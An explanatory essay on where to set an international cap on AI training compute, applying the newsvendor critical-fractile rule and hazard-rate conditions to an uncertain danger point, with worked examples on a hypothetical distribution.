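# Where to set a cap on AI training compute when one error costs more than the other: the critical-fractile rule

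## One limit on training compute and an unknown danger point

A training-compute cap prohibits anyone from training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Several groups have proposed one as part of an international agreement on advanced AI, hoping to prevent systems that could escape human control or help someone commit mass murder. They have to choose the cap without knowing the danger point, the amount of computation it takes to create such a system. A cap above that point would allow a dangerous system, while one below it would rule out useful systems that would have done no harm. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cap would naturally go in the middle of the estimates. If allowing a dangerous system is worse, the cap should be lower. Decision theory puts it at a low quantile of the uncertainty about the danger point, and the ratio of the harms from the two mistakes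 determines which quantile. Operations researchers call that quantile the critical fractile.

### Training compute and its scale

To train an AI model, a computer works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, which many authors write as FLOPS. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, which comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

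Real training runs are far larger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI until someone can do it safely. The DeepSeek figure equals the output of some 21,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week.

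Numbers of this size are easier to handle as powers of ten. On that logarithmic scale, DeepSeek-R1 is at 24.6 and gpt-oss-120B at 24.7, and an increase of 1, an order of magnitude, means ten times as much compute. The scale suits training compute because it grows by multiplication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a fivefold rise each year, which is 0.7 on the scale. At that recent pace, an error of 1 in the cap equals about 17 months of growth.

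People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run and leave out later fine-tuning. By their 2024 figures, fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent and at most about 14 percent. The EU's AI Act leans towards counting everything. Even 14 percent moves a model by only 0.06 on the logarithmic scale, so that dispute hardly matters here. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, can matter much more. Keep the Future Human, an essay that calls for hard limits on AI, adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. The cap and the estimate of the danger point have to count compute the same way.

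### A cap and a reporting threshold

Governments have used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and safety requirements, but developers that meet those requirements can keep training above the threshold, whereas a cap would require them to stop. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government and share safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It was rescinded on 20 January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

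A reporting threshold only determines whom regulators watch, so they can raise it as the industry trains larger models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10²⁶ threshold as one that should rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. Reporting on 81 models would give regulators a lot to review, but a cap at the same level would prohibit all of them. A cap can't rise whenever the leading developers reach it, because then it would not restrict anyone.

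Heim and Koessler think regulators should use training compute only to identify models that need a closer look, then choose safeguards based on test results. Compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, since any threshold would include some harmless models and exclude some harmful ones.

MIRI agrees that a limit on capabilities would be better in principle, but objects that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a sufficiently dangerous one may be impossible to contain. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. Developers can estimate compute before a run begins, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a test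 after training leaves time to act. It plainly does for a model that produces biased text, but it might not for one that could escape the laboratory, and in that case a limit set in advance on an input such as compute is about the only kind that works.

The size of a training run may also become a worse proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it as a proxy for now but expresses doubt that it will remain sufficient, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute and because what they do with a model after the main run can also create danger.

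### The danger point and the two mistakes

T is the cap and X is the danger point, both written as exponents of ten, so T = 27 means a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. X, the danger-onset compute, is the smallest amount of training compute that yields an unacceptably dangerous system, given the algorithms and data of the time. What counts as unacceptable has to be decided separately. MIRI has in mind a superintelligent system or an automated AI researcher, but someone who worries mainly about AI helping people make biological weapons could reasonably put X lower.

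MIRI says that nobody knows where X is. People can still use a probability distribution to express how likely they think different values are. The probabilities describe their beliefs, since X has one true value. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies, so the distribution gives a 10% chance that X is below its 10% quantile.

A made-up example helps. Suppose someone's beliefs about X follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its median at 28 and a standard deviation of 1.5. These numbers are hypothetical and come from no forecast. They give each possible cap a chance of being too high:

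| Cap T | Chance that X is below the cap | Chance that X is above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 98% |
| 26 | 9% | 91% |
| 27 | 25% | 75% |
| 28 | 50% | 50% |
| 29 | 75% | 25% |

Suppose the negotiators settle on 27. If X turns out to be 26, the cap is one order of magnitude too high, and anyone may lawfully train with up to ten times the compute at which danger begins. If X is 29, the cap is two orders of magnitude too low, and the agreement prohibits safe runs of up to a hundred times the cap.

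With undershoot, people lose whatever those missing systems would have done for them, from medical research to ordinary office work. MIRI, which favours a low cap, concedes that one set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Much of that loss is delay, because governments can raise the cap once they know more. Overshoot does no harm until somebody trains a model in the gap between X and T. With compute growing as it has, somebody probably would before long, producing the system that the agreement was meant to prevent. Governments could lower the cap afterwards, but the system would already exist.

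Most advice on setting limits stops at this asymmetry. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with adequate margins of safety but do not say how wide a margin is adequate for a given uncertainty. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to slam on the brakes. Taken literally, that would support a cap of zero. MIRI does not propose one, so it too is trading lost benefits against danger. Specialists who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how to set thresholds and what part training compute should play. Proposed caps range from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement to 10²⁷ in *Keep the Future Human*, a thousandfold difference.

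The problem is to choose a single limit T when the danger point X is uncertain and one kind of error is worse than the other.

### The newspaper seller

Shopkeepers face a small version of the same problem. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) describes a young man who buys newspapers each morning to sell on a street corner. He has to order before he knows how many customers will come. He earns a fixed profit on every paper he sells and takes a fixed loss on every paper left over, which goes for scrap.

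| The newspaper seller | The cap |
|---|---|
| Papers he orders | The cap, T |
| Papers customers turn out to want | The danger point, X |
| Leftover papers | Overshoot: T is above X |
| Customers who go without | Undershoot: T is below X |
| Loss on each leftover paper | Cost of overshoot, per order of magnitude |
| Profit missed on each absent paper | Cost of undershoot, per order of magnitude |
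| His sense of likely demand | The distribution for X |

If leftovers cost him more than missed sales, he should order fewer papers than he expects to sell. How many fewer depends on the ratio of the two costs. If a leftover paper costs nine times as much as a missed sale, he should order so few papers that he has leftovers on only one day in ten.

*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, traces the problem to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1888 studied how much cash a bank should hold when it cannot foresee withdrawals. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Marschak, Arrow and Harris, 1951) gave it a general form for a business that knows the probabilities of demand but not the demand itself. It is now called the newsvendor model.

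The newspaper seller's problem differs from this one in ways that matter. The seller can estimate demand from a year of past mornings, but nobody has ever observed X, so its distribution rests on judgment. His losses also grow paper by paper, whereas one dangerous system might do most of its damage however small the overshoot. *Parallel Optimization* mentions a more forgiving version of the problem, in which the seller may buy more papers at midday for a higher price or return unsold ones for more than scrap value. Raising a cap later is something like buying more papers at midday, but if the cap was too high, there is no equivalent of returning the unsold ones.

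### Whether anyone has applied the rule to AI

Nobody seems to have used the newsvendor model to set a compute cap. Eight searches in late 2026, five of a preprint archive and three of the open web, turned up no published example. This is fair evidence but not proof, because the searches could have missed work that uses the same reasoning under another name.

This arithmetic is familiar in work on AI. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys. A model estimates the probability that a kidney should stay in the normal order of offers to patients. Wrongly keeping it there carries a loss of 1 and wrongly diverting it a loss of β, so the average loss is lowest if the kidney stays whenever that probability is at least 1/(1+β). With β at 0.5, the cut-off is two thirds. This is the newsvendor formula with β as the ratio of the two losses, but here it sorts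 individual kidneys rather than placing a limit on an unknown quantity.

The closest formal work is *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In it, Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who does not know whether a technology is good or bad, and a firm that may know more and may care less about harm to others. The regulator learns as the technology grows and as time passes. They prove that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. It is best in the sense of giving the strongest guarantee against the worst that the firm's private knowledge and preferences could bring about. The regulator in their model is uncertain whether the technology is dangerous, but there is no separate unknown for the scale at which danger starts, so their result does not involve a quantile.

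Other papers come close on the subject and differ in the question:

- Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, caps the monthly chance of catastrophe when the regulator does not know how productive safety research will be. In his scenario, which borrows its numbers from the judgments of a forecasting group, the policy he studies leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed.
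- Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long rival countries can sustain a pause, given the cost of monitoring each other.
- *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) does limit FLOP, through tradable allowances, but for the sake of efficiency. It contains no danger point.

Gan's ceiling has to hold at every level of research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. This standard is stricter than the newsvendor's and works poorly for a compute cap. Under the made-up bell curve above, no value of X is impossible, however low, so a guarantee against every possibility would ban all training runs. To allow any training, a cap must accept some chance of overshoot, just as the newsvendor must accept some chance of leftovers to have anything to sell.

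## Why the best cap is a quantile fixed by the ratio of costs

The chance of overshoot that negotiators should accept depends on two costs. The marginal cost of overshoot, a, is the harm done by each order of magnitude by which the cap exceeds the danger point. The marginal cost of undershoot, b, is what people lose for each order of magnitude by which the cap falls short of it. The cost ratio r is a/b, so r is 100 if an order of magnitude of overshoot does a hundred times as much harm as an order of magnitude of undershoot. In the simplest case, a and b stay the same wherever the cap is and however far it is from the danger point.

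### Raising the cap by a small step

F(T) is the chance that the danger point X is below a cap at T. Every worked example here uses the same hypothetical bell curve for X, the illustrative distribution, under which F(26) is about 9%.

Suppose the cap is at T and the negotiators consider raising it slightly. If X is below T, the cap was already too high and the step makes the overshoot bigger, at a cost of a per order of magnitude. The chance of that is F(T). If X is above T, the cap was too low and the step saves b per order of magnitude. The chance of that is 1 − F(T). On average, then, the loss changes by this much per order of magnitude:

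a·F(T) − b·(1 − F(T))

While this is negative, raising the cap reduces the expected loss. Once it is positive, the cap is too high. The best cap is where the two terms are equal:

F(T) = b/(a + b) = 1/(1 + r)

That is the critical fractile. (X could also lie inside the small step itself. As the step shrinks, this possibility stops mattering, provided the harm builds up gradually from zero. If a dangerous system does most of its damage the moment the cap passes X, it matters a great deal, and the rule fails.)

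Suppose r = 10 and costs are measured in units of b. At a cap of 25, the chance that X is lower than the cap is 2.3%, so raising the cap costs 0.23 per order of magnitude and saves 0.98, and the negotiators should raise it. At 27, the chance is 25%, so raising the cap further would cost 2.5 and save only 0.75, and they should lower it. At 26, the cost and the saving are both about 0.91, so they can leave the cap there.

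The formula is easier to remember as odds. At the best cap, the odds against overshoot equal the cost ratio. If overshoot is a hundred times as bad as undershoot, the best cap is the one where the odds are 100 to 1 that X is above it.

The costs affect the best cap only through their ratio. Two governments could disagree about how much advanced AI is worth and still want the same cap, as long as the one that expects larger benefits also expects proportionally larger harm. They also need to agree on very little about X. Suppose both put the chance of danger below 24.5 at 1%, but one thinks X is probably around 28 and the other around 35. With r at 100, both should choose 24.5. The second government expects to lose more useful systems, but raising the cap slightly from 24.5 would bring it the same expected gain and the same expected harm as the first.

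Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) prove a similar result for shops in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*. A shop that sells out sees only its sales, not how many more customers would have bought. The paper therefore assumes that the seller knows the distribution of demand up to some level and nothing about it beyond. If that level is above the critical quantile, the seller should order the critical quantile, as if the whole distribution were known. If it is below, no amount of the same sort of data is enough to find the best order. For a compute cap, this means that the lower tail of the distribution for X deserves nearly all the attention.

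### Expected loss

Calculus gives the same answer and also shows that there is no better cap somewhere else on the scale. The expected loss from a cap at T is

L(T) = a·E[max(T − X, 0)] + b·E[max(X − T, 0)]

E means the average over the distribution for X. The first average is the expected overshoot, where overshoot is zero whenever the cap is too low, and the second is the expected undershoot.

On a graph of F, the expected overshoot is the area under the curve to the left of T. The cap overshoots by more than one order of magnitude when X is below T − 1, by more than two when X is below T − 2, and so on for every distance in between. Adding up all of those chances gives the area. Raising T slightly therefore adds a thin strip of height F(T). Similarly, the expected undershoot is the area between the curve and 100% to the right of T, and raising T removes a strip of height 1 − F(T). So the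 slope of the expected loss is

L′(T) = a·F(T) − b·(1 − F(T))

This is the expression from the small step, and it is zero at F(T) = 1/(1 + r). The slope itself changes at the rate

L″(T) = (a + b)·f(T)

where f is the probability density of X. A density is never negative, so the graph of the expected loss is a bowl, and the point where the slope is zero is the bottom. The bottom can be flat. If somebody is sure that X is not between 24 and 25, and the critical fractile falls exactly on that gap, every cap between 24 and 25 is equally good.

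If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that no amount of compute will ever produce a dangerous system, their expected undershoot is infinite under every cap, so they can't use L(T) to compare caps. The small-step argument still works because it only compares one cap with the next. Their F never rises above 70%, but that exceeds 1/(1 + r) for any r of 1 or more, so the rule gives them a finite cap.

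### Costs that change with the cap

The marginal costs need not be constant. Perhaps the tenfold increase from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP would bring people more than the one from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, and perhaps it would also do more harm if danger had already begun. Let a(T) and b(T) be the costs of a small step at T, and let r(T) be their ratio. The argument goes through as before and gives

F(T) = 1/(1 + r(T))

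If both costs double from one order of magnitude to the next, their ratio r doesn't change, and the best cap T stays at the same quantile. If r does change, T appears on both sides of the equation, and the negotiators have to solve for the T that makes the sides equal. When r rises with T, the left side goes up and the right side goes down, so they are equal at only one value of T. When r falls as T rises, they can be equal at several values, and the negotiators have to compare the expected loss at each one.

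It would be odd if the best cap depended on whether people measure compute in FLOP or in orders of magnitude. A quantile gives the same cap either way, because a 1% chance that X is below 24.5 is the same as a 1% chance that danger begins below 10^24.5 FLOP. The average, however, changes with the unit. In the illustrative distribution, the mean of X is 28, which corresponds to 10^28 FLOP, but the mean number of FLOP at which danger begins is about 10^30.6, nearly 400 times higher, because a few enormous values dominate it.

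The marginal costs do need converting. At a cap of 10^T FLOP, one order of magnitude is about 2.3 × 10^T FLOP for a small step, so dividing a cost per order of magnitude by that number gives a cost per FLOP. Both costs are divided by the same number, so r at that cap doesn't change. However, a cost that is constant per FLOP grows tenfold per order of magnitude each time the cap rises by one order of magnitude, so it matters a lot whether someone assumes a constant cost per FLOP or per order of magnitude.

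Suppose that the harm from overshoot is constant per FLOP, the loss from undershoot is constant per order of magnitude, and the two are equal at 24. Then r is 1 at 24, 10 at 25 and 100 at 26. In the illustrative distribution, the two sides of the equation are equal at about 25.4, where r is about 24 and the chance of overshoot is 4%. Negotiators who estimated r at 25 and treated it as constant would set the cap at 26.0. If they had estimated r at 26, they would have set the cap at 24.5. These two caps differ by a factor of about 30 in compute only because the negotiators estimated r at different points.

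### Cost ratios and caps

With a constant r, the illustrative distribution gives these caps:

| Cost ratio r | Chance of overshoot at the best cap | Best cap T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 27.0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 26.0 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 24.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 23.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 22.4 |

These are not recommendations. A cap of 24.5 is slightly below the compute DeepSeek used for R1, and a serious estimate of X would have to take into account what such models have proved able to do.

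Each tenfold rise in r lowers the cap by less than the one before. The cap falls by 2.0 orders of magnitude as r goes from 1 to 10, by 1.5 from 10 to 100, by 1.1 from 100 to 1,000 and by 0.9 from 1,000 to 10,000. The steps shrink because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster the further out it goes, so a smaller reduction in the cap is enough to make overshoot ten times less likely. Negotiators can therefore be quite wrong about a very high cost ratio without moving the cap much. Estimates of 1,000 and 10,000, for example, give caps about one order of magnitude apart.

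But that convenience depends on the shape of the curve. The logistic distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has thicker tails. With the same median and standard deviation, it gives nearly the same cap at r = 10, about 26.1. Each further tenfold rise in r lowers the cap by 1.9 orders of magnitude, so at r = 10,000 the cap is 20.4, compared with 22.4 for the bell curve. Few people's intuitions about X are precise enough to tell the two curves apart, yet at that ratio the caps differ by a factor of 100. With even thicker tails, each tenfold rise in r could lower the cap by more than the one before.

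The best cap also depends on the width of the distribution. For a bell curve, it is the median minus a fixed number of standard deviations that depends on r and equals 2.33 when r = 100. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of 1.5, the cap would drop from 24.5 to 21.0, and if it were 1, the cap would rise to 25.7. So when overshoot is the worse mistake, greater uncertainty about X justifies a lower cap, and research that narrows the uncertainty can justify a higher one even if the median doesn't move. When r is 1, the cap stays at the median however uncertain people are.

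### What a wrong cap costs

Negotiators will not hit the best cap exactly, so it helps to know how much they lose by missing it. Let r be 100 and count the losses in units of b, the loss from one order of magnitude of undershoot. The four caps below are the best one, one that is 1.75 orders of magnitude lower, one that is 1.75 higher, and the median:

| Cap T | Expected loss from overshoot | Expected loss from undershoot | Total |
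|---|---|---|---|
| 22.75 | less than 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 24.5 (best) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 26.25 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 10.9 |
| 28 (median) | 59.8 | 0.6 | 60.4 |

Setting the cap 1.75 orders of magnitude too low adds 1.3 to the expected loss, while setting it 1.75 too high adds 6.9, about five times as much. A cap at the median has fifteen times the expected loss of the best cap. Lowering the cap by a further order of magnitude adds at most 1 to the loss, because people lose only one more order of magnitude of useful systems. Raising it by a further order of magnitude adds an amount that climbs towards 100 as X becomes more likely to be below the cap.

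The same is true of mistakes about the ratio r. If the true ratio is 100 and the negotiators think it is 10, they will set the cap at 26.0 and the expected loss will be 8.4. If they think it is 1,000, they will set it at 23.4 and the expected loss will be 4.7. Someone who is unsure of the ratio should therefore lean towards the higher figure.

The best cap also looks bad in hindsight nearly every time. At 24.5, it is too low in 100 cases out of 101, by about three and a half orders of magnitude on average, and these cases account for seven eighths of the expected loss. If X later turned out to be 28, critics would be right that the governments had set the cap thousands of times lower than necessary, but that would be little evidence that the governments had chosen badly.

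### Where the rule came from

Edgeworth's bank faced a slightly more complex version of the newspaper seller's problem. According to Corinium Intelligence, an industry site, the bank could put its customers' deposits into long-term investments at a high rate of interest, short-term investments at a lower rate, or cash. If customers withdrew more than the bank had in cash, it had to cash in investments at a loss, and the loss was larger on the long-term ones. In *The mathematical theory of banking*, which he read to the British Association in 1886 and published two years later, Edgeworth could assume that withdrawals followed a bell curve, because the combined decisions of many separate depositors come close to following one. That reasoning doesn't apply to X, which is a single unknown, so a bell curve for X is just a convenient choice.

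Marschak and colleagues worked on their version of the rule at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1950. They wanted it to also suit organisations that don't sell anything, such as hospitals, so they included a penalty for running out of stock, which they noted may be very high. The best stock is the level at which the cost of buying and storing one more unit equals its expected benefit. In the simplest case, with a constant price and a penalty proportional to the shortage, the chance of running out should equal the cost of one more unit divided by the value of having it when somebody needs it. This is the critical-fractile rule, except that for them the worse mistake was to have too little.

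Earlier writers on inventories simply picked an acceptable chance of running out. Marschak and colleagues objected that this choice contains an unstated judgment about the damage from a shortage, and they wanted that judgment stated. They admitted that most organisations could estimate the damage only roughly, and suggested checking an estimate against the chance of running out that it implies. If demand follows a bell curve, a stock two standard deviations above average demand makes sense if a missing unit costs 44 times as much as a unit in stock. At three standard deviations, the ratio is 740.

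The same arithmetic works for a cap. A cap two standard deviations below the median, at 25 in the illustrative distribution, is best if r is 43, and one three standard deviations below, at 23.5, is best if r is 739. (Each is one less than the inventory figure because a unit in stock costs money even if someone uses it, whereas overshoot does harm only if X is below the cap.)

A forecast, like a cap, is one number chosen under uncertainty, and it can be too high or too low. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces the general result for lopsided losses to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer: if the loss grows in a straight line on each side of the truth, with a different slope on each side, the best forecast is a quantile. The econometrician Clive Granger showed in 1969 that if the loss is the same in both directions and the distribution is symmetrical with a single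 peak, the best forecast is the median, whatever the exact shape of the loss. If X has such a distribution, a cap at the median is therefore right for many losses besides the straight-line loss with r = 1, and the case for a lower cap rests on the claim that overshoot is worse.

The newspaper seller knows the distribution and uses the lopsided loss to find the quantile. In 1978, Koenker and Bassett used the same loss to estimate a quantile from data when the distribution is unknown, by finding the line through the data with the smallest total loss. Their method, quantile regression, is now a standard tool in statistics. It can't estimate X, because there are no past danger points to fit a line to.

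### Which losses make a quantile the best choice

Gneiting worried that people often ask forecasters for a single number without saying what it is for, then score it by whatever measure is customary. In one of his simulations, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always predicts the true average. The optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician has by far the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has the lowest error relative to the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who knows both the process and the scoring rule, does at least as well as the other three on every measure.

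An expert's "best guess" for X might be a median, a mean or a cautious low figure, and each would lead to a different cap. The negotiators need the expert's full distribution for X, or at least the quantile set by their cost ratio.

The theorem that Gneiting presents, which he credits to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), identifies exactly which losses call for a quantile. Let α be a number between 0 and 1. Assume that the loss is zero when the cap is exactly right and never negative, and that it changes smoothly as the cap moves, except possibly at X itself. Then the α-quantile is the best choice for every distribution on a bounded range if, and only if, the loss has the form

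L(T, X) = (1{T ≥ X} − α)·(g(T) − g(X))

Here 1{T ≥ X} is 1 if the cap is at or above X and 0 if it is below, and g is any function that never decreases. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, calls such a loss generalized piecewise linear. The loss is (1 − α)·(g(T) − g(X)) for overshoot and α·(g(X) − g(T)) for undershoot, so the ratio of the overshoot weight to the undershoot weight is (1 − α)/α. This ratio is r, so α = 1/(1 + r). Gneiting likewise describes α as reflecting the possibly different costs of predicting too little and too much.

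The function g lets the costs change along the scale. The costs are constant per order of magnitude if g(T) = T, and constant per FLOP if g(T) = 10^T. The best cap is the same quantile in both cases, so the rule still holds when the units change.

The "only if" half of the theorem means that, unless the loss has the right form, the costs alone don't determine which quantile is best. The best cap is still some quantile of the distribution for X, as any cap is, but the right quantile changes with the distribution, so the argument about costs can't be separated from the argument about X. With a loss of the right form, economists and ethicists can argue about r while forecasters argue about X, and neither group needs to know what the other concluded.

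This simplicity has a drawback. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), citing work by Taylor, notes that quantiles show how often losses occur rather than how large they are. Suppose r = 100 and someone becomes more pessimistic about the worst cases, moving half of the 1% of probability below 24.5 down to 15. The best cap is still 24.5, because the expected loss rises by the same amount for every cap near 24.5. People who think a possible danger point of 15 should lower the cap probably don't believe that the cost of overshoot is constant per order of magnitude, and they may well be right.

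For AI, the theorem's condition is doubtful because it requires a single g to describe both mistakes. If the step from 26 to 27 counts twice as much as the step from 25 to 26 when the cap is too high, it must also count twice as much when the cap is too low. There is no particular reason to expect this of compute. The benefits of larger models might grow slowly and steadily while the harm from a dangerous one grows quickly, in which case r depends on where the cap is, as in the example with mixed units. The small-step argument still works in that case, but not if the harm arrives all at once when the cap passes X.

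## Where the quantile rule fails, and what replaces it

The quantile rule assumes that harm grows in proportion to how far the cap exceeds the point where danger begins, so a cap that is barely too high does little harm. This fits some dangers. For example, if larger models gradually made it easier to design a pathogen, a little more compute above that point might mean a little more harm. The assumption fits loss of control poorly, because a system that escapes its developers may do the same damage whether it was trained with twice the compute at which danger begins or a hundred times as much.

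### A catastrophe with a fixed cost

The simplest alternative gives the catastrophe a fixed cost, K. People bear all of K if the cap T is above the danger point X, and none of it if T is below X. (Like the quantile rule, this supposes that somebody will eventually train up to the cap.) Undershoot still costs b per order of magnitude, so the expected loss is

L(T) = K·F(T) + b·E[max(X − T, 0)]

Suppose the negotiators raise the cap by a small step. If X is below T, the cap was already too high and the step changes nothing, because people can't suffer the same catastrophe twice. If X is above the new cap, the step saves b per order of magnitude. The step does harm only if X lies inside it, and the chance of that is f(T) per order of magnitude, where f is the probability density of X. This is the possibility that the derivation of the quantile rule could ignore, and now it is the only one that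 counts against raising the cap. The slope of the expected loss is

L′(T) = K·f(T) − b·(1 − F(T))

and it is zero when

f(T)/(1 − F(T)) = b/K

The left side is the hazard rate at T, written h(T). It is the chance, per order of magnitude of compute, that danger begins in the next small step, given that it has not begun yet. The negotiators should raise the cap until the hazard rate reaches b/K.

If K is 100b, the catastrophe is as bad as withholding 100 orders of magnitude of useful compute. The next tenth of an order of magnitude is then worth allowing only if the chance that danger begins within it is less than 0.1%, equivalent to a hazard rate below 1% per order of magnitude. In the illustrative distribution, the hazard rate is 0.8% per order of magnitude at 24, 3.7% at 25 and 12% at 26, and it passes 1% at about 24.2.

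| Cost of the catastrophe, K | Hazard rate at the best cap | Best cap T | Chance of overshoot | Quantile-rule cap with r equal to K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25.8 | 7.3% | 26.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 24.2 | 0.52% | 24.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 23.0 | 0.04% | 23.4 |

The fixed loss gives a slightly lower cap in each row. A straight-line loss with r at 100 exceeds a fixed loss of 100 only if the cap overshoots by more than one order of magnitude. Caps this low would rarely overshoot by that much, so the fixed loss is usually larger. For values below about 5, the fixed loss gives the higher cap.

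With a bell curve, though, it hardly matters which rule the negotiators use. If the loss is fixed with K at 100 and they mistakenly use the quantile rule with r at 100, they choose a cap of 24.5 and expect to lose 4.5 units of b, compared with 4.4 at the best cap. A catastrophe can also combine a fixed loss with one that grows with the overshoot. If K is 100 and each order of magnitude of overshoot adds a loss of 100, the best cap is 23.9.

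With a fixed loss, economists can no longer argue about costs while forecasters separately argue about X, because the right chance of overshoot depends on both the costs and the uncertainty about X. With K at 100, that chance is 0.33% if the standard deviation of X is 1, 0.52% if it is 1.5 and 1.1% if it is 3, which gives caps of 25.3, 24.2 and 21.2. Under the quantile rule with r at 100, it would be 0.99% in all three cases. When people are fairly sure where danger begins, lowering the cap a little greatly reduces the chance of overshoot, so the right chance is lower.

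To use the hazard condition, the negotiators also need forecasters to estimate how likely danger is to begin near a given point, whereas the quantile rule requires only the chance that it begins below that point. A forecaster can provide this estimate by giving two nearby quantiles. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 0.5% below 24.1 and at 1% below 24.5 implies a hazard rate of a little over 1% per order of magnitude between them. Few people could give such estimates with any confidence, and the result depends on the small difference between two small numbers.

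### When the hazard rate falls

The condition h(T) = b/K picks out the best cap only if the hazard rate rises with compute. Rewriting the slope of the expected loss shows why:

L′(T) = (1 − F(T))·(K·h(T) − b)

If the hazard rate h is rising, the slope of the loss is negative below the point where h equals b/K and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at that point. If the hazard rate is falling, the signs reverse, so the loss is highest at that point and the best cap is at one of the two ends of the range.

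Suppose that danger cannot begin below 24, and that above 24 the hazard rate is 2/(T − 19). This is another made-up distribution. The hazard rate starts at 40% per order of magnitude, drops to 20% at 29 and is down to 10% at 39, and the average danger point is 29. Somebody might hold beliefs of roughly this shape if they thought that danger is probably close, but that if the next few orders of magnitude turn out to be harmless, compute alone was never going to be the problem. The expected losses, in units of b, are as follows:

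| Cap T | Expected loss if K = 4 | Expected loss if K = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 27 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 31 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 39 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| No cap | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The hazard condition gives a cap of 27 when K is 4 and 31 when K is 6, and each is the worst possible cap for that K. With no cap, the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, at a cost of K. With a cap at 24, it never happens, but people lose all the benefit between 24 and the danger point, an average loss of 5. So the negotiators should prohibit everything above 24 if K is above 5, and allow everything if K is below 5. Estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 for K therefore lead to opposite policies, while the quantile rule gives a cap of about 24.5 for any ratio in that range.

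A constant hazard rate produces the same all-or-nothing choice, and it follows from a fairly ordinary belief. If the danger point in FLOP follows a power law, which statisticians often use for quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, then its hazard rate per order of magnitude is constant.

People's hazard rates more likely rise for a while and then fall. This happens for anyone who thinks there is some chance that no amount of compute will ever be dangerous, because if danger has still not begun at very high levels, "never" becomes the most likely explanation. If the chance of "never" is 30% and the illustrative distribution holds otherwise, the hazard condition has two solutions when K is 100. The lower one, at 24.4, is a local optimum. Above the higher one, at 32.3, each further rise in the cap reduces the expected loss again. But those gains would outweigh the catastrophe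 only if people went on benefiting from more compute up to about 10^247 FLOP, which nobody will ever perform, so in practice the cap at 24.4 is the better choice. When K is 10, the lower solution is 26.2, and having no cap is better only if the benefits continue past 10^42 FLOP. The fall in the hazard rate therefore matters only if K is small or if people believe that extremely large training runs would be enormously useful.

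### What economists found about unknown tipping points

Environmental economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, because lakes, fisheries and ice sheets may also change abruptly at a level nobody knows. *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2021) surveys the models and classifies them by what triggers the event, what happens after it and what form the damage takes.

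Their own work on groundwater is the closest to a compute cap. In *Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel, 2002), a manager pumps fresh water from an aquifer near the coast. If the water falls below some critical level, seawater rushes in. The manager does not know that level, and seawater costs a fixed penalty. Pumping more brings a benefit now and lowers the water further. The problem is a mirror image of the cap, since the danger lies below the present state and not above it, but the condition for stopping is the same. The manager should let the water fall until the gain from lowering it a little more equals the hazard rate times the penalty. (The penalty enters as a yearly interest charge, because the benefits come year by year.)

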